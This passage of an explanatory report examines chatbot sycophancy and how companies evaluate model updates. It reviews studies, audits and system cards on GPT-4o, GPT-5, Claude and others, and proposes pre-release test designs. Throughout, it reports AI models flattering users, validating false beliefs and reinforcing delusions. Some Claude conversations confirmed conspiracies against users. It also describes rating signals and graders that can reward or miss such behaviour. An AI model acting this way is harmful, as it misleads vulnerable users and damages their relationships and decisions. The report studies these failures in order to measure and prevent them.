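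When the researchers grouped the conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion, they found that Claude had most often validated what the user already believed and had seldom invented anything outright. Users asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed that government agencies or family members were conspiring against the user. These conversations resemble the ones Moore and colleagues collected, but they come from general traffic rather than from people who had reported harm.

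The 0.076% figure is approximate. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but the model could still have confused "moderate" with "severe". If it wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the 0.076% would be errors. The first filter missed roughly a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, which would make the figure too low.

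The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they seldom knew what the user did next. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it. Most expressed no regret and still held the belief.

### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average. This was true for false beliefs, value judgements and actions, and was consistent across conversation topics.

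The ratings were also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgements in ways that didn't fit their own values, and many of these users said they regretted it. Some had sent a message Claude had drafted and then complained that "it wasn't me". Thumbs ratings can therefore reflect harm that users notice, but someone who has just come to believe in a conspiracy against them may rate the conversation positively.

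Higher ratings for conversations with disempowerment potential could make a worse model look very slightly better in an A/B test. Suppose 80% of ratings are positive in ordinary conversations and 85% in those with disempowerment potential (both figures are invented). If a candidate model doubles the share of conversations with disempowerment potential from 5% to 10%, the overall share of positive ratings rises from 80.25% to 80.5%. Few companies would choose a model for a gain that small, but they couldn't tell from the ratings that the candidate was worse.

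The study doesn't prove that people gave a thumbs-up *because* Claude had validated them. People who want comfort may give higher ratings whatever the answer, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more critical one. Some of the positive ratings may also be deserved. For example, Claude can create potential for disempowerment by writing someone's entire message to a partner, but the sender may have good reasons to be glad of the help.

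The share of rated interactions with disempowerment potential rose during 2025, most sharply around June, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise continued gradually for months, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any one cause. One possible explanation they give is that as models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people click thumbs-down to report them, so personal conversations make up more of the rated data. Training on those ratings could then reward validation more, even if users' preferences hadn't changed.

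Anthropic doesn't have to train directly on these ratings, so the researchers also tested a reward model that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited a disempowering answer, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to choose among the answers. Giving it more answers to choose from didn't much change how often it chose disempowering ones. The reward model evidently lacked the strong preference for disempowering answers that the thumbs ratings suggest, but it didn't steer much away from them either.

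### GPT-4o and GPT-5 compared

Logs from different models come from different users with different problems, but an audit can give every model the same opening message. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 14 openings about conspiracies, manic ideas and home-made theories. The language model Kimi K2 then played a trusting user willing to follow the chatbot into delusion.

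Most researchers test models through an API, the interface that lets other software send messages to a model. Kirgis and colleagues did this, but also had research assistants paste Kimi's messages by hand into ChatGPT, where ordinary users would type them. Each conversation lasted 20 turns. Two assistants marked every instance of eight behaviours in ChatGPT's answers and rated the strength of each from 1 to 3 points. The table shows the average points per turn.

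| Behaviour | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | GPT-5 in ChatGPT | GPT-4o by API | GPT-5 by API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.66 | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.77 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 | 1.06 | 6.59 | 1.02 |
| Pushing back | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| All four harmful behaviours | 7.40 | 2.26 | 12.70 | 1.95 |

In ChatGPT, GPT-5 scored 0.78 points per turn for sycophancy, less than half of GPT-4o's score. The difference is 0.88 points, with a margin of error of about 0.6. Kirgis and colleagues describe GPT-5's score as nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. That description is loose, because the score comes to about 16 points over 20 turns, which could mean sixteen mild compliments or five strong ones. GPT-5 still scored higher for sycophancy than for pushing back.

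The assistants often disagreed about which answers were sycophantic, and the correlation between their scores for individual turns was only 0.21. Random disagreements tend to cancel out over 280 turns, but a shared bias wouldn't. Assistants who pasted messages into GPT-5 presumably knew which model was answering, which could have biased their scores. The main results held when GPT-5 did the grading, though it was then grading its own family of models.

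Testing only through the API would have exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. GPT-4o's overall score for harmful behaviour was 6.5 times as high as GPT-5's through the API, but 3.3 times as high in ChatGPT. Scores for sycophancy alone differed little between the API and ChatGPT. The largest difference was in how strongly GPT-4o reinforced delusions.

A short test would have missed much of the difference too. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 reinforced delusions about equally in the first few turns and diverged sharply in the second half of the conversation. GPT-4o suggested outside help mostly near the start, while GPT-5 did so increasingly as the conversation continued. Even a 20-turn conversation is far shorter than the longest ones that Moore and colleagues collected.

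### The same name, a different model

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 API results with August results for the same 14 openings. GPT-5's harmful behaviours outweighed its helpful ones by about ten to one in August, but the helpful ones clearly predominated by October. The comparison covers only the API, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 changed as much inside ChatGPT.

OpenAI may have replaced the model without changing its name. The researchers used an API address that, according to OpenAI, always leads to the version of GPT-5 currently in ChatGPT. A change in the test could also have caused the reversal, but that is less likely because GPT-4o scored about the same in both months.

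Unannounced updates are a problem for anyone who compares versions from outside the company. If an auditor tests GPT-5 in August and a competitor's model in October, a difference in the results may come from an update to GPT-5 that the auditor didn't know about. Auditors can avoid this by testing both models in the same week, through the same interface, and repeating the test later. A company's A/B test avoids the problem because users talk to both versions over the same period and the company knows which version each user got.

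Kirgis and colleagues conclude that such changes make safety benchmarking "practically for naught". That seems too pessimistic, because GPT-4o's results were stable over the same two months. An audit still shows how a model behaved on the day of the test, but the result may not apply to the model now offered under the same name.

### What a neutral prompt misses

The audit used ChatGPT's temporary mode, so the chatbot had no information about the user beyond the current conversation. In ordinary use, a user may have told it weeks earlier that they are lonely. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested whether such information changes a model's verdict.

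Researchers took 200 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, the Reddit forum about personal disputes, and asked seven models to judge the narrator of each post as a stranger. They then sent each model the same post as a message from the user. They counted a response as sycophantic if the model condemned the stranger but not the user. Because the method compares each model's two judgments, a model that is lenient towards everyone doesn't count as sycophantic.

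When the user was the narrator, the models dropped between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of their critical verdicts. GPT-5 judged 143 of the 200 narrators to be in the wrong, but withheld that judgement in about 58 of those cases when the narrator was the user. It made the opposite change in only about two cases.

Some of this gap may come from a difference in the prompts. The researchers explicitly asked for an evaluation of the stranger but sent the user's version without any instruction. A model may hold back criticism because nobody asked for it, as well as because it concerns the user.

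That objection doesn't apply to the effect of emotion, because the user's post stayed the same in those tests. Li and colleagues told the models about the user's recent mood in the system prompt or an earlier user message. Most models became more sycophantic, especially when the user was lonely or distressed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, sycophancy on the Reddit disputes rose by 17 to 25 percentage points.

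The models often avoided giving a verdict rather than openly siding with the user. A test that counts only endorsements would miss this. For example, the endorsement rate that Cheng and colleagues used excludes answers that take no clear side. Someone who tests a chatbot with only the candle plan may get the calculation showing a $2 margin, while a user who has also mentioned feeling lonely may get only sympathy about how stressful it is to start a business. All seven models came out in 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may respond differently.

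### What users notice

Some users test chatbots for sycophancy themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, covering the second half of 2025. Users described giving ChatGPT deliberately bad business ideas, asking other chatbots the same question, and pretending to be somebody else to see whether the answer changed.

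Some people found sycophantic praise merely irritating, and one complained that answers to technical questions always opened with a compliment. Others worried that constant agreement fed their health anxiety or encouraged people to cut off their friends. But people dealing with trauma or isolation often wanted an affirming chatbot, and Noshin and colleagues argue that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake.

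These posts show what some users perceive, but not how chatbots behave or how many users mind sycophancy. The researchers found the posts by searching for 73 words related to sycophancy, and people who never noticed any flattery had no reason to write about it. Those who did notice could also be wrong about when it began. One user recalled that the April release of GPT-4o was objective and that ChatGPT became too agreeable only after May, although OpenAI withdrew the April update for sycophancy.

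## How providers have judged updates since the rollback

In its post-mortem of 2 May 2025, OpenAI also described how it would judge later updates. Most importantly, it promised to treat bad behaviour by a model, including deception, unreliability and personality problems, as a reason to stop a launch. It said it would act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's doubts could have stopped HH.

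The company also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It said it would sometimes offer a model to volunteers before launch, in an "alpha" test. Volunteers may catch problems that employees miss, but they probably like the chatbot more than most users do, so such a test is better for finding faults than for measuring what the average person wants.

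Some of these promises are easy to check, because OpenAI publishes its announcements and many of its test results. The promise to block launches is much harder to check, since companies rarely reveal that they have rejected a model.

### The sycophancy scores for GPT-5

Three days before it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" since the rollback, but it didn't describe the change. The company may have removed thumbs ratings from the reward, reduced their weight, or kept them and added a penalty for flattery, and each choice would affect the next model differently.

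OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. If these reminders have any effect, they should shorten conversations, so the company was evidently willing to give up some engagement. But users can dismiss a reminder with one click on "Keep chatting".

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reported sycophancy results from an offline test and from early A/B tests. The offline test used prompts that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad answer. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 (64% lower) and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In a random sample of answers from the A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

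The improvement is probably real, because the offline and live results agree. The live results come from a random sample of real conversations, so they can't be explained by the company writing test prompts that its new model happens to handle well. Kirgis and colleagues, who used their own conversations and raters, also found that GPT-5 in ChatGPT scored less than half as high as GPT-4o for sycophancy.

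The size of the improvement is harder to determine. The card doesn't define the offline scale, so 0.145 could mean that 14.5% of the answers were sycophantic or that the average answer was mildly so. Its sycophancy section also doesn't give the number of live answers OpenAI examined. If the company had checked 5,000 answers from each model and found 100 sycophantic ones from GPT-4o and 31 from GPT-5, the fall would be 69%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 79%. With samples of that size, the difference between free and paying users could easily be due to chance.

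If the grader that scored answers for sycophancy during GPT-5's training was also used to test the finished model, the test would miss any sycophancy the grader can't detect. Suppose 10% of the old model's answers are sycophantic, but the grader detects only the blatant cases, which make up 6% of all answers. Training cuts the blatant cases to 1.2% and leaves the subtler 4% unchanged. The measured rate would fall by 80%, but the true rate would fall by only 48%, from 10% to 5.2%. Testing on live conversations wouldn't fix this if the same grader rated them. OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether training and testing shared a grader.

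The sycophancy results also don't include figures on return visits. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether users in the A/B tests came back less often to the less flattering model, or how much engagement OpenAI was prepared to lose.

### The backlash against GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT, and some users protested. They found GPT-4o more human and engaging, and GPT-5 stiff and robotic, according to Surge AI, a company that evaluates models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users.

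About a week after the release, OpenAI also announced a "warmer and friendlier" GPT-5. *GPT-5 is now friendlier than before* (Gülen, 2025) quotes two of the company's examples of the new style, "Good question" and "Great start", which OpenAI described as "not flattery". Such phrases are harmless when the question is good, but they are a mild form of sycophancy if the model uses them regardless of the question.

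Fla reports in *OpenAI updates GPT-5 for warmer, more approachable chat responses* that OpenAI's internal tests showed no increase in flattery after the change. OpenAI had promised this kind of check in May, but Fla gives no figures. OpenAI published the scores in the system card before it made the model warmer, so they don't measure the effect of the change. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmer models make more errors, which suggests that OpenAI also needed to retest accuracy.

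The protests show that some people were strongly attached to GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* points out that users can form powerful bonds with a model without having delusions. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. If one in a hundred of them complained online, 12,000 people would be complaining.

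The protests don't show which model most people preferred. People who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to post about it. The protesters had also lost a model without warning after using it for months, and might have objected even if they would have chosen GPT-5 in a blind comparison. Not everyone who complained wanted more praise. According to TechRadar, users initially found GPT-5 both robotic and sycophantic.

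### Code orange and code red

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI replaced the default GPT-5 model with a version that it had trained, with help from more than 170 mental health experts, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI reported that this work led to 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 before and after the update and saw its behaviour improve sharply, so the update may explain their result.

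OpenAI's safety tests compared the October version with the model from 15 August, which presumably already had the warmer tone, so they don't show whether the October version was safer than the less warm GPT-5 that OpenAI first released. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it couldn't detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation.

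By mid-October, Altman was ready to make ChatGPT friendlier again. He wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Users could choose a personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". After the April rollback, OpenAI had argued that a single default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users, and a choice of personalities is a reasonable response to that.

Choosing a friendly personality shouldn't change ChatGPT's assessment of whether the candle plan will work. To check this, OpenAI would have to test each personality separately for sycophancy and accuracy. Comparing people who choose "friendly" with those who choose "candid" wouldn't be enough, because the two groups may ask about different things and want different answers.

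The same month, Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he called the competitive pressure the greatest OpenAI had ever faced. He also said the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

This goal was consistent with OpenAI's August statement, which still treated daily returns as a sign of usefulness. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement". The memo shows that OpenAI also had a commercial target for daily use, so a candidate update that brought people back more often would help the company reach it, whatever their reason for returning.

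A 5% increase would be hard to achieve through model updates alone. Nie and colleagues tested eight versions of Meta's character model after launch, and only one raised breadth, the closest comparable measure, by 5% or more. OpenAI could also reach its target by attracting new users or adding features. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that OpenAI chose any particular model to meet the target.

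In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. According to Schechner and colleagues, he called for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT. This could mean finding conversations in which users reported errors and training the model to avoid those errors. It could also mean training the model to win more side-by-side comparisons, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o through LUPO.

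OpenAI has since described a use of feedback that doesn't reward a model for being liked. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it collected conversations in which users had flagged factual errors and measured how often the new model repeated the flagged error or made any other. This kind of test can miss false answers that users believed and so didn't flag. The card doesn't clarify what Altman meant in December. OpenAI also didn't explain in August how it had changed its use of feedback, so outsiders can't tell whether it reversed that change during the code red.

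### GPT-4o's withdrawal and advertising

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. This figure understates GPT-4o's popularity, because only paying users could choose it. If 5% of all users pay (an assumed figure), 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the choice. Some people who preferred GPT-4o may also have stayed with the default out of habit. Even so, the figure suggests that the protesters were a small minority.

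Only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily users still used GPT-4o, so OpenAI risked losing few users by withdrawing it. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would give up a model that raised return visits across its whole user base, but it does show that the company was willing to anger some of its most attached users.

OpenAI also started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, for people on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. This gave it a new reason to want more use. A subscriber pays the same amount each month however many messages they send, and each message costs the company computing time. An advertiser pays more when people see more advertisements. If a free user sends 300 messages a month and sees an advertisement after every tenth one, a model that prompts 20% more messages will increase the number of advertisements from 30 to 36. (These numbers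 are invented.)

OpenAI said that advertisements wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it didn't optimise for time spent. Even if it keeps both promises, it can still choose between models by how often people return, and people who return more often see more advertisements. In August 2026, OpenAI announced unlimited text chats for free and Go users. This helps people who can't afford a subscription and gives the company more conversations in which to advertise.

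### What OpenAI published about its 2026 models

In May 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), the model is more accurate and more personalised, with fewer gratuitous emojis, and these changes could make people rely on it more. Paying users could keep the previous model for three months. This was an improvement on the sudden removal of GPT-4o, and close to what Platformer recommended, which was to give people at least several months to adjust.

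The increase in personalisation was a good reason to publish a new sycophancy score, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agreed inappropriately more often when they had a profile of the user. The safety sections of the GPT-5.5 Instant card include no such score, but they do include tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which another model plays a difficult user over a long conversation. These tests matter for people in distress, but a model could pass all of them and still praise a user's bad plan.

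OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August 2026 with updated versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the new model "offers a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful". It also reports that, on financial, medical and legal prompts, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. The announcement gives no figure for sycophancy, and neither do the safety sections of the system card. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy internally, but these documents don't show whether it has risen or fallen since GPT-5.

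The announcement also shows how OpenAI wants people to judge an answer. In its example, a user asks whether they can cycle to the beach after work without getting soaked. OpenAI prefers the new model's reply because it answers the question first, identifies wind as the bigger problem and leaves out unnecessary detail, which are all criteria of usefulness. The reply ends with an offer to watch the forecast and send an alert if rain appears. That offer could be a helpful service or just another reason to keep chatting, and finding out which would require looking at what users did next.

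#### The promise to block a launch

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on self-harm in simulated conversations, but OpenAI released it after seeing no increase in bad responses in a live experiment. The decision seems to go against at least the spirit of that promise.

There are good arguments for OpenAI's decision. With HH, the company had relied on whether users liked the answers, but with GPT-5.6 it checked the live answers themselves for undesirable responses. The offline tests were also deliberately difficult. OpenAI explained in its GPT-5.1 system card that its offline conversations at that time were close to a worst case. They were typically very long and began with bad answers from earlier models, so the new model had to break an established pattern. A model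 can get worse at this without getting worse in ordinary conversations.

But people in a crisis may have conversations that resemble the worst case. As the earlier power calculation showed, a live experiment can easily miss a change that affects so few users. OpenAI's description of the live experiment omits the number of participants and the smallest increase the experiment could have detected. Without those numbers, outsiders can't judge how much weight to give the live result relative to the offline one.

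OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 Instant despite statistically significant declines in its offline test scores on gore and sexual content. The gore score fell from 0.867 to 0.703, where a higher score means fewer violations. OpenAI used an additional filter to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users, so the model's test results overstate how much of it they could see. Still, OpenAI evidently doesn't treat every offline safety score as a guardrail metric, a measure that must not get worse for a new version to be released.

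OpenAI only partly kept its promise to explain the limitations of each update. It disclosed the worse self-harm result for GPT-5.6 Sol in the system card, but not in the announcement aimed at users. The announcement linked to the card, but few ordinary users are likely to read it.

The cards also make a gradual decline hard to spot. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on mental health than the GPT-5 model from October 2025, though better than the August version. GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on emotional reliance, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Several small declines can add up even if no single test detects one. OpenAI warns that scores from different cards generally aren't comparable because its tests, graders and policies change, so readers can't add up the changes from card to card. Testing every new model against the same old one would solve this.

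In the most recent results, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas of the simulated conversations. The card also includes a rule that models shouldn't encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. This could conflict with a target for daily use, since people who depend on a chatbot tend to come back.

### Anthropic, Meta, Google and xAI

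Anthropic has tested OpenAI's models as well as its own. A competitor may be inclined to find faults, but it has no stake in getting the models released. In 2025, Anthropic used a Claude-based agent to simulate thousands of conversations with OpenAI models that predated GPT-5. Many of the conversations were long and involved unusual scenarios. Anthropic was somewhat concerned about the potential for harm from sycophancy in every OpenAI model except o3, a reasoning model.

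Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude gave a reason to distrust thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it doesn't show how much weight Anthropic gives ratings or return visits when choosing between versions of Claude.

Meta has published more about how live usage affects its decisions, including the exact measures it used to judge its AI characters. But Nie and colleagues reported no sycophancy results for the characters. Li and colleagues warned against letting a predicted engagement score decide a launch, but they didn't describe a measure of user welfare that could replace it.

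Independent tests are one way to compare providers that publish different information. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared models' responses to personal and workplace conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest for sycophancy, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the highest. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were in between, and xAI's Grok 4.20 Reasoning scored moderate to high.

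These rankings apply to particular models more than to companies, as the gap between the two Claude models shows. OpenAI had also replaced GPT-5.4's successor in ChatGPT by the time the study appeared. The scores also don't explain why Gemini or Grok responded as they did. A high score could come from training on users' approval, from choosing between finished models by approval, or from something else. Outsiders could distinguish these explanations only if Google and xAI disclosed which user signals they train on and which measures they use to decide releases.

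### Lawsuits, regulators and legislation

By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had talked with ChatGPT about suicide before he killed himself in April. After they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The accusations don't prove that the company put engagement before safety, but courts can order companies to hand over internal documents, which might eventually show what OpenAI's managers knew when they approved HH.

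In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and xAI, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. Among other things, it asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release. The answers could show regulators which measures the companies use to decide on a release. This kind of inquiry isn't an accusation that a company broke the law.

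In December 2025, state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and asked them to test for such outputs before release and to allow independent audits. Attorneys general can sue under existing consumer protection laws, though the letter created no new law.

California's law on companion chatbots has been in force since January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know are minors to take breaks. An earlier draft would also have restricted unpredictably timed rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. The law doesn't restrict which measures companies use in an A/B test, so a company can comply and still release whichever model brings people back most often.

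## Test designs that would reveal sycophancy before release

Before releasing a model, companies could measure much more than ratings and return visits. Some of the additional tests take a few hours, but others take months, which is a problem for a company that replaces its model several times a year.

### Scoring conversations from the test

An A/B test produces thousands of conversations with each model. A company can draw a random sample from both groups, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, have another model judge which answers are sycophantic, and compare the two rates. This comparison can reveal sycophancy even when users don't mind being flattered.

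Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes this kind of scoring on a large scale, but for released models and not in an A/B test. A classifier searched about 639,000 conversations from different users and picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated judge assessed whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations.

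A behaviour this common doesn't require a huge test. By the earlier sample-size formula, a company could detect a rise from 9% to 11% with about 3,300 such conversations per group. These make up about 6% of all conversations, so the classifier would have to sort through about 55,000 per group to find that many.

Automated judges make mistakes, but some mistakes matter more than others. If a judge catches a share $s$ of the sycophantic conversations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then

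$$\text{measured difference} = (s - f) \times \text{true difference}.$$

With $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.05$, a true rise of 3 points is measured as 2.25. These errors make the test less sensitive but don't favor either model. A judge that errs more often with one model is a bigger problem. Suppose both models are sycophantic in 9% of conversations, but the candidate's warmer tone makes the judge wrongly flag 8% of its other conversations instead of 5%. The candidate will then appear 2.7 points more sycophantic than the other model. People therefore need to check a sample of the judge's decisions for each model separately. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) repeats a complaint that researchers typically use judges that nobody has compared with human opinion.

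The judge can be sycophantic too. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models endorse a user's counterargument more readily when the user sends it as a follow-up message than when the models see both arguments side by side. A company should therefore show its judge the whole exchange as a disagreement between two other parties.

It also has to tell the judge what to look for. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) provides eight statements, such as "Showed excessive flattery", that people or models can rate after reading a conversation. Language models using the scale reliably distinguished chatbots told to flatter the user from chatbots told to challenge the user, but two release candidates would differ much less. The ratings also don't depend on who is right, so support for the candle plan would get the same score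 whether the margin was $2 a box or $12.

Privacy makes the judge harder to check. Anthropic's researchers relied on automated grading and read only a small number of conversations, which users had given them permission to review by sending feedback. Those conversations may be unusual, so a judge that does well on them could do worse on the rest. A company could instead ask a random sample of test users for permission. Some would refuse, but the company could at least compare how often the judge flags conversations from users who agree and from users who refuse.

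Anthropic also tests new models on real conversations in which an older Claude was sycophantic. The new model continues the conversation as if it had written the earlier answers. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. This method needs no live users, but it can make a new model look better than it is. If some of the older model's failures were due to chance, even an identical copy would do better on a second attempt. A fair comparison therefore requires rerunning the older model on the same conversations.

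### Asking from both sides

Anyone can check the candle plan by doing the arithmetic. Most quarrels have no such answer, but a company can still test whether the verdict depends on who is asking. It describes a dispute between two people, A and B, and has the model say who is more in the right, once with A as the user and once with B. Over many disputes, the measure is

$$F = P(\text{sides with A} \mid \text{A is the user}) - P(\text{sides with A} \mid \text{B is the user}).$$

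$F$ can be calculated without deciding who was right. It is 0 if the verdict doesn't depend on who asks, 1 if the model always takes the user's side and −1 if it always opposes the user. A model that sides with A 80% of the time when A asks and 50% when B asks has an $F$ of 0.3.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek for sycophancy. They presented 1,000 disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, each from both people's perspectives, and counted a model as sycophantic if it cleared the user of blame both times. This measure can confuse sycophancy with leniency, since a model that rarely blames anybody will also clear both people.

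*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a cleaner design with 60 disputes. Each prompt contains both people's accounts, so the facts stay the same when the researchers swap the labels "me" and "them" or the order of the accounts. A difference between the verdicts therefore comes from the labels or the order, and the researchers can separate the two effects by comparing all four versions.

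These tests cost little to run, but a company has to run them on the product it will release. ChatGPT cleared both people 24 percentage points more often on its consumer website than through the API. DeepSeek did so less often on its website (43%) than through the API (82%). Klem and Peters couldn't tell which features of the products caused the differences. A company can find out by testing a candidate with and without its system prompt. That comparison would also have helped to explain HH.

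Opposite-sides tests, which swap the people in a quarrel, miss flattery that doesn't involve a dispute, such as praise for every business plan. A company can adapt the test by presenting the same business plan once as the user's own idea and once as a friend's idea that the user considers foolish. Some of the prompts should also include earlier conversation, because *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that it often makes models more sycophantic.

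### Why benchmarks disagree

Companies could save work by using published benchmarks, but two benchmarks can give the same model opposite rankings. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

*SycEval* tests whether models change their answers to mathematical and medical questions when a user objects. It found "sycophantic" behaviour in 58% of cases, but that total includes the 44% of all cases in which the model moved to a correct answer. The model moved to a wrong answer in only 15%. A company that trained its model to lower the total could end up with a chatbot that doesn't correct its mistakes when users point them out. *ELEPHANT* measures how far models protect a user's self-image when giving advice, for example by accepting a one-sided account of a quarrel.

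Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 covered open agreement with checkable claims. Only one covered subtler deference to a user's abilities, such as lowering the standard for their work. A model can therefore do well on most published tests and still overpraise a bad manuscript. *Syco-bench* has separate tests for taking sides, copying the user's position, favouring the user's ideas and accepting delusions, and models' scores on the four were only weakly related.

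*Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites research in which measured sycophancy changed substantially when the user's input was phrased as a question instead of an assertion, so both models should answer identical prompts before a launch decision. The company should also keep the results of different tests separate, because an average could hide a rise in flattery if scores on medical facts improved.

### Surveys about what happened next

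An answer can pass all these tests and still be useless. To find out whether advice worked, a company has to ask people after they have had time to try it. Measuring engagement is a poor substitute. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot in which people with the full set of language-model features used the chatbot more, partly because it prompted them each week to try the features. Their mood scores didn't differ significantly from those of the other groups.

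Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who had used a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks rated their conversations as more helpful, so asking "Was it helpful?" could reward flattery again. It would be better to ask what the person did and what came of it. For example, two weeks after her conversation, the candle seller could say whether she had resigned and how many boxes she had sold. *Beyond Chat* (2025) also suggests measuring progress towards a goal, emotional well-being and signs of dependency, such as less willingness to seek help elsewhere.

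Most people ignore surveys. This distorts a comparison mainly when different kinds of people answer in each group, which a flattering model may cause. Suppose advice works for 60% of users in each group, and 30% of the old model's users respond whether or not it worked. With the new model, 36% of those whose advice worked respond, out of gratitude, but still only 30% of the others. The survey would show success rates of 60% for the old model and 64% for the new one, although the two are equally useful.

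The company would have a warning, because the overall response rate would be 33.6% for the candidate and 30% for the old model. Equal response rates don't guarantee an unbiased comparison, but a clear difference should make the company distrust the result. It can also pay a small random sample of users to respond and compare their answers with the volunteers'.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends specifying, before a study begins, which changes would count as harmful and why. If a company chooses its survey questions after seeing the results, it can nearly always find one that favours the candidate update.

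### Guardrails

Extra measurements won't change a launch unless the company has decided what to do with them. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's launch rule. At least one success metric has to improve significantly, and every guardrail metric has to stay within a set margin of its old value. No metric may decline significantly, and the experiment has to pass checks, for example that the two groups have the intended sizes. In one of the paper's examples, Spotify hopes to increase time spent on music without reducing time spent on podcasts.

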